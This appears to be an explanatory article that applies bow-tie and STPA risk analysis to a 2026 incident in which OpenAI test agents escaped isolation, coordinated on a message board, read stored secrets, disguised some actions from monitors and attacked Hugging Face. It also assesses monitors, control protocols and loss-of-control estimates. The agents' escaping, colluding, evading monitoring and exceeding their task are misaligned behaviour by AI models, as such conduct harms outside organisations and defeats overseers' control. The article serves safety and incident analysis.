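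| Preventive barrier | State | Owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model reviews risky actions and can block them | Existed for customers; OpenAI left it off during the tests | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Sandboxes and network controls keep agents off the internet | Existed and failed | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Agents cannot communicate with one another | Absent: OpenAI intended it, but the shared service did not keep users apart | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
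| Staff respond to an alert by stopping the test (27 June) | Degraded: the alert worked, but staff let the test continue | On-call response staff | OpenAI |
| Staff repair the shared service and cut off access (5–6 July) | Worked for about two days | Incident responders | OpenAI |
| Someone confirms that the environment is safe before tests resume (7 July) | Absent (inferred, because OpenAI describes the restart but no such check) | Unknown | OpenAI |

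The entry for 27 June is the most informative. The monitoring tool detected unusual activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and move through the network. Responders could have ended the run, but the chain failed at the "decide" step, when on-call staff advised that stopping was not required. OpenAI has since announced that it is developing severity levels that will define when staff must escalate. This suggests, but does not confirm, that staff in June had no clear trigger.

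A second degradation factor was that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. In July, the leaders repaired the compromised service without realising that its users were cooperating. Rebuilding it erased the messages, but the agents created a new board within three days.

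OpenAI also explains why the isolation had gaps. Some research tasks needed software packages or web pages, so the company balanced security against usefulness. This trade-off is a documented degradation factor for the network controls. In their accounts, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face mentions a rival or a launch date as a reason for continuing the tests, so an analyst who suspects commercial pressure should leave it off the diagram until someone finds evidence.

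The agents' own restraint doesn't appear in the table either. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but went ahead anyway, and at least one refused to take part. Such restraint is valuable, but it can't count as a barrier against the same agents' misbehaviour because it isn't independent of the threat.

### The right side: the victim noticed first

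| Mitigating barrier | State | Owner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff | Absent from these tests; OpenAI had used it mainly for internal coding | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Security staff detect the agents and stop the tests | Worked too late to limit the attack | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer warns the organisation under attack | Absent until 20 July, after the attack was over | OpenAI | OpenAI |
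| Hugging Face detects the intrusion | Worked, but probably slowly (inferred) | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face removes the intruder and replaces credentials | Worked | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| A public authority intervenes | No information beyond a report to law enforcement | Unknown | Hugging Face |

#### Detection

Hugging Face detected the attack with software that uses a language model to sort security signals. It then closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. The company did not disclose exactly when it detected the attack, but wrote that the intruder moved through its systems "over a weekend" and that it responded "earlier this week". The first intrusion was on a Saturday, so the agents may have had two days before they were detected. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within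 minutes on any day. The degradation factor was probably slow alerting at weekends, although the company does not say so.

The safeguards on commercial AI models were certainly another degradation factor. When Hugging Face asked these models to analyse the attack, the safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. A safeguard that prevents misuse on one organisation's diagram can therefore weaken a mitigating barrier on another's. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 events in hours. As a control, it recommends choosing and testing such a model before an emergency.

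OpenAI found its connection to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating something else. According to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, and that activity had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) had written less precisely that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally".

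To stop the agents, responders began ending the tests at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's stores and took control of a machine underlying the test environment. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to disable the tool, but if the agents could have done so, the tool was not an independent barrier.

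#### Attribution

OpenAI took about nine days from the first intrusion to identify its agents as the likely attackers. Before then, on 17 July, it wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace credentials that it had found among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials. This suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident.

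Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found the name or whether anyone recognised it. An earlier exchange of technical evidence might have shortened the search, but the two companies' reports do not mention an agreed procedure for sharing it.

Slow attribution did little extra harm to Hugging Face, because the company could remove the intruder without identifying it. The delay mattered more for everyone else, because only OpenAI could shut down the source. OpenAI's agents kept working between the end of the attack and 19 July, this time against OpenAI.

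#### The victim and the authorities

Hugging Face's defences belong in a second diagram, in which the threat is an intruder who uploads a harmful dataset and the top event is losing control of a production server. They appear on the right of OpenAI's diagram only because the agents happened to attack a company that had them. If the agents had attacked a small charity with no night-time security staff, those two rows would be empty. OpenAI cannot choose its agents' victims, so it should not rely on their barriers when deciding how strong to make its own.

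Neither company records any action by public authorities on the main line. Hugging Face informed law enforcement and OpenAI informed the European Commission, but the companies themselves detected, traced and stopped the attack. An authority may have acted without either company mentioning it, so the public authorities row should be white, not red.

### How OpenAI's changes fit the diagram

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. But it later found another version running, which it shut down on 29 July. A shutdown order covers only the copies that someone has listed, even inside the developer's own network.

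Its longer-term plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The table compares the plan with the gaps on the diagram.

| Gap on the diagram | Change announced in August 2026 | Question that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failed | Two separate layers of network control for high-risk tests | Could one fault defeat both layers? |
| No rule required staff to stop the test (inferred) | Staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | How many false alarms will they receive? |
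| Nobody monitored the agents' reasoning | Monitoring of training and tests, with staff on call at all hours | Can agents mislead the monitor? |
| The May observation did not reach the July responders | A common procedure for escalating misbehaviour | Which post is answerable for it? |
| No check before the restart (inferred) | Rules on who may approve a restart | What evidence must that person see? |
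| The victim received no timely warning | Rules on who decides to notify affected parties "where appropriate" | How soon must the warning arrive? |

The 30-minute rule is the greatest improvement because it requires staff to make the decision that was missing in June. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and they then have another 30 minutes to dismiss it. Had the rule applied to the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, so that stopping it would not depend on someone being awake.

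OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If that means just over a day, the alert would have come on 10 July, after the top event but before the break-in. The monitor is therefore probably a mitigating barrier for this incident, and OpenAI still needs better isolation to prevent another.

The monitor might miss actions that agents disguise. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its monitors see. Both statements can be true, because a log can accurately record a disguised command and still mislead the monitor.

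#### What the diagram makes plainer, and what it adds

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had already reported the missed warnings, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also pointed to gaps in governance. The diagram shows more precisely that the June response lacked a rule telling staff when to stop the test. They already had a working detector and the means to stop it, so a better detector would not have helped.

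The diagram raises two questions that OpenAI's plan barely addresses. The first is what conditions a developer must meet before resuming tests. OpenAI restarted them on 7 July, two days after finding a serious compromise, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The second is how quickly a developer must warn a possible victim. OpenAI set deadlines in minutes for alerting its own staff but announced none for telling outsiders.

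Ownership is also still vague. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must join a response and who can make the main decisions, but its report names no single post responsible for isolating tests. A post-mortem for security chiefs goes further. According to a summary by one of its authors, published by the training organisation SANS, it calls for a named person to own each agent system, with authority to shut it down agreed in advance.

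The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These proposals for learning from incidents are degradation controls. If the late-May episode had been independently reviewed, the July responders might have known what they were dealing with.

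### What the lines leave out

The largest omission is coordination among agents. A bow tie shows a threat meeting a barrier, and a reader naturally imagines one attempt. Suppose that a sandbox holds against 999 out of 1,000 attempts and that 1,200 agents each try once, independently. The chance that at least one escapes is:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

These invented figures show how a barrier that looks excellent against one agent may work poorly against many. If the 1,200 agents could not communicate, about one would escape on average, but with a message board, the first to escape can tell the others how, and all of them may get out.

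The agents also divided the work. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that assigned tasks to others, and estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. An analyst could add "agents share what they discover" as a degradation factor on every barrier, but this would split one shared cause into many entries, as happens with commercial rivalry.

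The diagram also cannot show how the failures in May and June contributed to the one in July, because a bow tie has no way to represent a feedback loop. OpenAI had trained the research model while the first message board and the unauthorised internet access were available. Some training runs rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and OpenAI found that such behaviour increased over time. A failed barrier therefore helped to produce a model that was better at getting past barriers.

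Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Some of the 198 may be impossible, and giving agents an acceptable way to report this might make attempts to break out much rarer. But it would not stop an attempt that had already begun, so under the rules it does not belong on the main line.

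CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The diagram tends to make the security explanation look stronger, but only because its rules exclude training from the main line, so it is not evidence that alignment mattered less.

### Why this was easier to draw afterwards

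The reconstruction started from a known outcome, so it includes only the service in OpenAI's research environment that agents used and the June alert that turned out to matter. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received that month. Letting the test continue looks careless if there were two, but it looks like an ordinary mistake if there were 500 and the other 499 were harmless.

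The same problem affects OpenAI's claim about its new monitor. The company improved the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the monitor should be good at catching that incident. A fairer test would use misbehaviour its designers had never seen and count false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, a batch of 30,000 runs would produce 30 false alarms, and staff would have half an hour to dismiss each one.

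A diagram drawn in June could not have identified the flaws that the agents later used, because nobody at OpenAI knew about them. It could still have prompted staff to ask who had to stop the test if agents attacked the shared service. OpenAI already had records of such attempts from May. To find out how much a diagram would have helped, researchers could give the June records to safety engineers who have not heard of the attack and ask them to mark the weak barriers. If most of them missed the decision to continue the test, the reconstruction would be clear more because of hindsight than because of the method.

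### How much the incident says about a catastrophe

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get". The incident shows that agents can break through a developer's isolation, cooperate in large numbers and attack another company without the developer noticing for days.

It is much weaker evidence about whether people could contain a more dangerous system. One contained incident is compatible with very different rates of success. Mitigating barriers that contain only one such incident in five would still have a 20 per cent chance of containing the first. Luck may also have helped. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons they do not know. Hugging Face removed what remained, but nobody knows how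 it would have coped if all 700 agents had continued.

The agents' aims also limited the harm. They were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An AI system trying to survive would have had reason to hide copies of itself while it had access to so many computers, and the July attack did not test any of the right-hand barriers against that.

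OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards. In preliminary tests after the incident, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when OpenAI restored the instructions and software it uses for customers. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but less so about a developer's most capable models, because somebody has to test those with the safeguards off to find out how dangerous they are.

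## How far can the diagram and its numbers be trusted when barriers fail together?

A bow-tie diagram can show which barriers people rely on, but it is a poor basis for calculating how likely a loss of control is, because its barriers may fail together. In June 2026, researchers published a diagram with a probability for every barrier. Changing only the assumption about joint failure can raise their result from about 12 per cent to about 38 per cent.

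### A diagram with a probability on every line

The study appeared on Preprints.org without journal review. The researchers believe it is the first public bow tie to fully quantify human loss of control over advanced AI. The analysis covers the period to 2070.

The diagram has six threats: an AI system that repeatedly improves itself, power-seeking, deceptive alignment, loss of corrigibility (an AI system's openness to correction), subversion of off switches, and malicious misuse. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers. The six consequences range from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, and each has two or three mitigating barriers.

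The researchers gave each threat and barrier a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. These define a triangular distribution, in which values near the most likely one are most common. A computer drew a value for every input, calculated the probability of the top event, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median result was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

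Many of the inputs have weak support. For 11 of the 17 preventive-barrier entries, the researchers note that they found no direct quotation for the figure and inferred it from a source's more general statements. They put the chance that a sandbox fails at 60 per cent, partly because of games in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade a human guard to release it. Such games show how persuasive one person can be, which is only loosely related to whether software can escape from an isolated server.

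Some entries also break the rules for drawing the diagram. "International governance AI frameworks" doesn't specify who detects, decides or acts, and a subverted off switch is listed as a threat, although it is a failed barrier.

### The same inputs under other assumptions

The calculation for each line multiplies the probability of the threat by the probabilities of failure on demand of its barriers. For self-improvement, the barriers are containment, compute controls (limits on the computing power available for training) and alignment techniques:

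0.15 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.0162

The table applies this to all six lines, using the study's most likely values. The last two columns and the other recalculations below are this reference's own arithmetic. Because of rounding, the rows do not add up exactly to the totals.

| Threat and its probability | Barriers and their probabilities of failure | If barriers fail independently | If they fail together as far as possible |
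|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, 0.15 | Containment 0.6; compute controls 0.4; alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| Power-seeking, 0.18 | Red teaming and audits 0.5; international governance 0.55; compute controls 0.4 | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| Deceptive alignment, 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.6; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 2.7% | 9.0% |
| Loss of corrigibility, 0.12 | Oversight protocols 0.55; monitoring 0.5; alignment techniques 0.45 | 1.5% | 5.4% |
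| Subverted off switches, 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; spare kill switches 0.6; compute controls 0.4 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Malicious misuse, 0.10 | Licensing 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Total | | 12.4% | 37.7% |

The total of 12.4 per cent is slightly below the published median because four of the threat ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

The last column uses the same inputs but assumes that the barriers fail together as often as possible. On the first line, compute controls are the most reliable barrier and fail 40 per cent of the time. If the other two always fail when compute controls do, all three fail together 40 per cent of the time, and the line's probability is 0.15 × 0.4 = 6 per cent. This is the highest value the inputs allow, not a forecast. The true value could be below 12.4 per cent if some barriers tended to work when others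 failed, but that seems unlikely for barriers that share people, money and technology.

Compute controls appear on three of the six lines. If they failed outright, for example because developers learned to train dangerous models with little computing power, the total would rise to 21.1 per cent. The researchers tested how sensitive their result was to four groups of barriers, but not to compute controls. Varying compute controls across their stated range would shift the result by about 11.5 per cent of its value in either direction, more than any of the four groups did, including alignment techniques at 10.5 per cent.

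Adding up the six lines assumes that only one threat can lead to the top event, although a power-seeking AI system may well be deceptive too. This assumption matters much less, since treating the six lines as independent gives 11.8 per cent.

### Why the range is so narrow

A range of about three percentage points is surprisingly narrow for a forecast that runs to 2070 and rests on inferred inputs, and it comes from drawing the 23 inputs independently. In almost every run, some values are high and others low, and they largely cancel out, just as the total of 23 dice is nearly always close to the average. The result would be 4.3 per cent with every input at its lowest and 30.1 per cent with every input at its highest, but independent draws almost never come near either extreme.

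Errors in the estimates are unlikely to cancel out like this. If experts are too optimistic about controlling AI, they are probably too optimistic about most of the barriers. If a single shared factor moved all 23 inputs up or down together, the 90 per cent range would run from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, more than five times as wide, even though each input's own range stayed the same.

The same problem seems to affect the study. When the researchers raised only the six threat probabilities together, from their lowest to their highest values, the result rose from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent, well outside the published range at both ends. They still take the narrow published range as a sign that the result is robust under their assumptions, but acknowledge that correlated failures could make the risk higher than their model's estimate.

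Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most current models of AI risk treat their inputs as independent, an assumption that is rarely justifiable. In their example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling such links properly is laborious, because ten inputs form 45 pairs and the 23 inputs here form 253.

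### A severity score that means something else

The researchers also report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of one to ten, "conditional on the top event", and take it as a sign that mitigation would work in most scenarios. Their own formula does not support this reading. It multiplies the probability of the top event by the failure probabilities of the mitigating barriers and by a severity rating, then adds up the six consequences:

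| Consequence | Chance that its barriers all fail | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure collapse | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Economic breakdown | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 8 | 1.80 |
| Lock-in of non-human values | 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39 | 9 | 3.51 |
| Marginalisation or extinction | 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.2275 | 10 | 2.28 |
| Global cascade of failures | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 | 10 | 2.75 |
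| Total | | | 14.06 |

Multiplying 14.06 by the 12.8 per cent probability of the top event gives 1.8, close to the published score. The score therefore appears to be so low because it includes the chance that control is never lost. A score conditional on the top event would leave out the 12.8 per cent factor, but it would be about 14 on a ten-point scale, because the formula adds consequences that can happen together.

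According to the table, a loss of control would lead to marginalisation or extinction in 23 per cent of cases. It would lead to at least one of the six consequences in 39 per cent of cases if the consequences overlapped as much as possible, and in about 85 per cent if they were independent.

### Shared failures among AI safety techniques

Technical measures, like institutions, do not fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the effect in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the techniques always fail on the same occasions, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

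To see which case is closer to reality, they compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques rely on feedback during training: from people, from another AI model, or from a weaker supervisor to a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions:

- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
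- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but carry the wrong lesson into new situations.

Other combinations overlap less. In AI debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and the argument might expose a deceptive system. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, only the last condition on the list would clearly cause both techniques to fail. Adding debate to representation engineering may therefore protect more than adding a third kind of feedback to the first two, though nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

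Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on their own reading of the literature. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems. They list it in their table as not prone to deception or collusion, but write in their text that it may be prone to both. Even if two techniques share a weakness, we can't tell from that how often they would fail together.

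Their analysis still exposes a weak line in the June diagram. Two of the three barriers against deceptive alignment are corrigibility training and alignment techniques, and a deceptive model might get past both by pretending to have learned. Only monitoring would then be left, and the line's probability would rise from 2.7 per cent to 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5).

### What could disable several institutions at once

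The barriers in AI governance share causes of failure that have little to do with technology.

One political decision can weaken several barriers at once. In July 2026, a single EU law postponed the duties on high-risk AI in all 27 member states. A diagram with a box for each national authority would have shown 27 barriers, all of which one vote could delay. In the June study, compute controls, international governance and licensing all depend on governments, and the total would rise to 32.7 per cent if governments abandoned all three.

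The same national budget may pay for a regulator, a public institute that tests models, and the staff who would run an emergency response, so a spending cut could weaken all three in the same year. A levy on developers would protect the money from that cut, but it would make the regulator depend on the companies it supervises.

Several frontier developers relied on Irregular for tests, and its isolation failed for more than one of them. If a regulator hires the same evaluator as the developer, the two evaluations are not independent.

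Competitive pressure can weaken several of a developer's barriers at once. The same pressure can also discourage a government from intervening if ministers fear that another country will take the lead.

A simple formula shows how much one such cause matters. If a shared cause disables every barrier with probability c, and the barriers otherwise fail independently, then:

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × P(barrier 1 fails) × … × P(barrier n fails)

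In an invented example, three barriers each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, so all three fail together once in 1,000 times. If a shared cause that disables all three also occurs one time in 20, they fail together 5.1 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often. Adding a fourth barrier exposed to the same cause would lower this only to 5.0 per cent, whereas halving the probability of the shared cause would lower it to 2.6 per cent. The same pattern holds whenever the shared cause is much more likely than the barriers all failing separately at the same time.

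Teams can look for shared causes by comparing barriers across the diagram instead of following one line at a time. For each barrier, they write down who funds it, who can abolish it, who supplies its information and who tests it. Any person or organisation listed for several barriers is a possible source of common-cause failure, and the team should mark it on each of those barriers.

### What a straight line cannot show

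Barriers can also defeat one another while each works as intended. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Workers restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices.

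The automatic system and the relief devices worked as their designers intended, so a bow tie could have shown both as green that morning. Someone who already knew about the interaction could have drawn it as a threat, but the diagram provides no way to discover it.

People also still assumed that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Tests had once shown this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. Similar incidents had already occurred at other Shell sites, without an explosion. Test results for AI models can go out of date faster, since developers may change a model many times after an evaluator has tested it.

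Opponents who adapt cause a different kind of error. Jackson and colleagues point out that most risk models describe one likely attack against one fixed defence, whereas attackers and defenders keep responding to each other. Suppose that thieves make 50 attempts a year on each of two routes to a model's weights, and that each route's barrier fails one time in ten, so ten attempts succeed. The developer then improves the first barrier so that it fails one time in 100. A static calculation gives 5.5 successes a year, but if the thieves move all 100 attempts to the second route, ten still succeed.

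### A regulator and a developer as a control loop

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Leveson helped to develop, starts from control instead of failure. It asks how a system could enter a dangerous state even if no part of it breaks. An analyst works through four steps:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, with the commands going down and the information coming back.
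3. Ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. Work out why someone might give an unsafe command or fail to give a necessary one.

Researchers have begun to use STPA for AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), the controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) emphasises each controller's process model (its beliefs about the thing it controls) and control algorithm (how it chooses a command). Many losses come from a flaw in one of these.

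The loop below redraws a hypothetical regulator that can order a developer to stop using a model. A bow tie would show the regulator as one box on a line.

| Part of the loop | In this example |
|---|---|
| Controller | Regulator |
| Process model | What the regulator's staff believe about the model's abilities, uses and safeguards |
| Control algorithm | Their rule for ordering a halt and for lifting it |
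| Command | Halt order |
| Controlled process | Developer's use of the model |
| Feedback | Incident reports, test results and interviews with the developer's staff |

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which the halt order could be unsafe.

| Unsafe command | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator does not give a necessary order | An AI system keeps acting beyond its authorisation | Test results describe an earlier version of the model |
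| Regulator gives an order that causes harm | The halt also switches off an AI monitor that watches other systems | Regulator does not know how the developer uses the model |
| Order comes at the wrong time | Copies have already left the developer's servers | Developer waited until the reporting deadline |
| Order lasts for the wrong time | Regulator lifts the halt while a copy is still running | Developer's list of copies is incomplete |

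Errors of timing and duration may be especially hard to prevent, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. The second row is perhaps the most useful, because analysts use the bow-tie test to judge whether an order is strong enough to stop a threat, but not whether an order that works also does harm.

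The loop also shows that the regulator's orders can change what the company reports. Suppose a developer has ten incidents in a year and reports eight. The regulator responds with an expensive halt. The next year there are 12 incidents, but staff have become more cautious about what they call an incident and report only six. The regulator sees reports fall from eight to six and relaxes its supervision, although the danger has grown. A bow tie could record "incomplete reporting" as a degradation factor, but it would not show that the regulator's action made the reporting worse.

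Something similar weakened supervision at Moerdijk. Dutch inspectors visited once a year, and their feedback was more about the company's paperwork than about the plant. They mainly checked that the company had the right documents, with a few spot checks on whether people followed them.

The analyst turns each finding into a constraint. Here, the developer would have to tell the regulator about a significant change to the model before using the changed model. The regulator would also receive some information that the developer's management could not filter, such as logs sent directly from the servers, and would need evidence from someone other than the developer before lifting a halt.

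STPA gives no probability, and a full control structure with developers, evaluators, cloud companies and several governments would be much harder to read than a bow tie. Koessler and Schuett recommend bow ties to AI companies but only "encourage" STPA, a weaker grade on their scale. They value the bow tie for its simplicity and STPA for its breadth. A sensible compromise is to draw the bow tie first, then apply STPA to the few institutions that several lines depend on.

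### Can the bow tie be repaired?

Supporters of the method answer these criticisms in part by chaining diagrams together. A chain can follow a longer sequence of events, but it still moves in one direction, so it cannot show how a regulator's order changes next year's reports. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes extending the diagram to nonlinear systems. If that meant drawing every interaction, the diagram would lose some of the simplicity that makes people use bow ties.

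Critics may also have treated older accident models unfairly. In the Swiss cheese model, devised by the psychologist James Reason, barriers are slices with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, argues that critics such as Leveson misunderstood this model. The model allows for a shared cause, since one pressure could open a hole in every slice. The problem arises when someone multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if the barriers failed independently.

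#### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network deals with shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain event to the events that depend on it, with a probability for every combination. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new government turns against AI regulation. Two barriers each fail 90 per cent of the time if it does and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each barrier fails 26 per cent of the time overall:

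0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

A bow tie that assumed independence would put the chance of both failing at 0.26 × 0.26, or about 7 per cent. The network gives 17 per cent:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.17

The network also updates its probabilities as events occur. If the first barrier fails, the chance that the second will fail rises from 26 to 65 per cent (0.17 ÷ 0.26), because the first failure is evidence that the government has changed course. A team using a bow tie might then take comfort from the second barrier without realising that it has become much more likely to fail.

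However, Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network cannot contain a feedback loop. An analyst can get around this by repeating the network for each month or year, but that requires many more estimates. The probability tables also grow quickly, and an event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. Where experts have little evidence, the added detail may only make guesses look precise.

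#### A picture for discussion

Many practitioners would say that the diagram shouldn't have numbers on it at all. In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, McGrath, Manton and colleagues (2017) describe the method as qualitative and object to defining it as just a fault tree joined to an event tree. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, says in *Where did bowtie come from* that its bow ties have promoted a shared understanding of risk across the industry. It adds in *Keeping bowtie active* that a finished diagram is only a snapshot and needs to be reviewed as the organisation changes.

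Using the diagram without numbers avoids false precision but doesn't address the problem of common-cause failure. Extra barriers on a line can still give false confidence, so shared causes of failure need to be marked on a qualitative diagram as much as on a quantitative one.

Numbers can still be useful for comparison. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement between models on which measures matter most may be more valuable than an accurate total. The June study shows limited agreement of this kind. Its total rises more if compute controls fail outright than if alignment techniques do, and more if alignment techniques fail than if international governance does. This order is the same whether the remaining barriers fail independently or together as far as possible, although the totals differ greatly. The order still depends on the inferred inputs, so it is a reason to examine compute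 controls more closely, not proof that they matter most.

### Is there evidence that the method works?

Researchers have published many bow ties but little evidence that drawing one reduces accidents. In their 2016 review, de Ruijter and Guldenmund conclude that the bowtie method lacks a consistent approach, and they do not claim in their summary that it prevents harm. This inconsistency makes the method harder to test, because a good result with one version would be weak evidence that another works.

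Studies in healthcare come closer to measuring results. The Health Economics Unit's *Bow tie analysis how to guide* (2024), written for Britain's National Health Service, describes how Kerckhoffs and colleagues analysed nine events in an intensive care unit. The events involved moving patients within the hospital, unplanned removal of breathing tubes, and communication. The team found 79 missing barriers that the unit could have introduced and made 37 practical recommendations. This shows that the method produces ideas, but a count of missing barriers does not measure whether fewer patients came to harm afterwards. The count also depends on how strictly the team defines a barrier.

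The evidence for STPA is better in one respect, although it does not involve bow ties. Leveson describes a 2022 comparison of STPA with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) at a fertiliser plant. In a HAZOP, a team works through a design and asks what would happen if, for example, a pipe had no flow. The HAZOP team produced 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate STPA team, which did not know about the fire, found the flaw with less than half the people and time.

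That is a fair test, because the answer came from a real event and neither team knew it. But it is a single case, and Leveson has an obvious interest in the outcome. She accepts that there are very few scientific comparisons and that the published ones have weaknesses. That STPA did better than HAZOP doesn't show that it would also do better than a bow tie, especially when applied to a regulator or a treaty.

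A diagram of AI catastrophe is harder to check than one of a fertiliser plant. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but there are no records of the catastrophes that AI risk models describe. Even waiting until 2070 would provide little evidence. If humans had kept control by then, that outcome would have had a probability of 87.2 per cent under the model that predicted a 12.8 per cent risk and 62.3 per cent under the version in which barriers fail together, so it would favour the first model by a factor of only 1.4.

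Barriers are much easier to test individually than together. A developer can plant unauthorised actions in its logs and count how many its monitors find, and a regulator can time an emergency order. To learn which barriers fail together, they would have to test several at once, under the same staff shortage or with the same evaluator unavailable.
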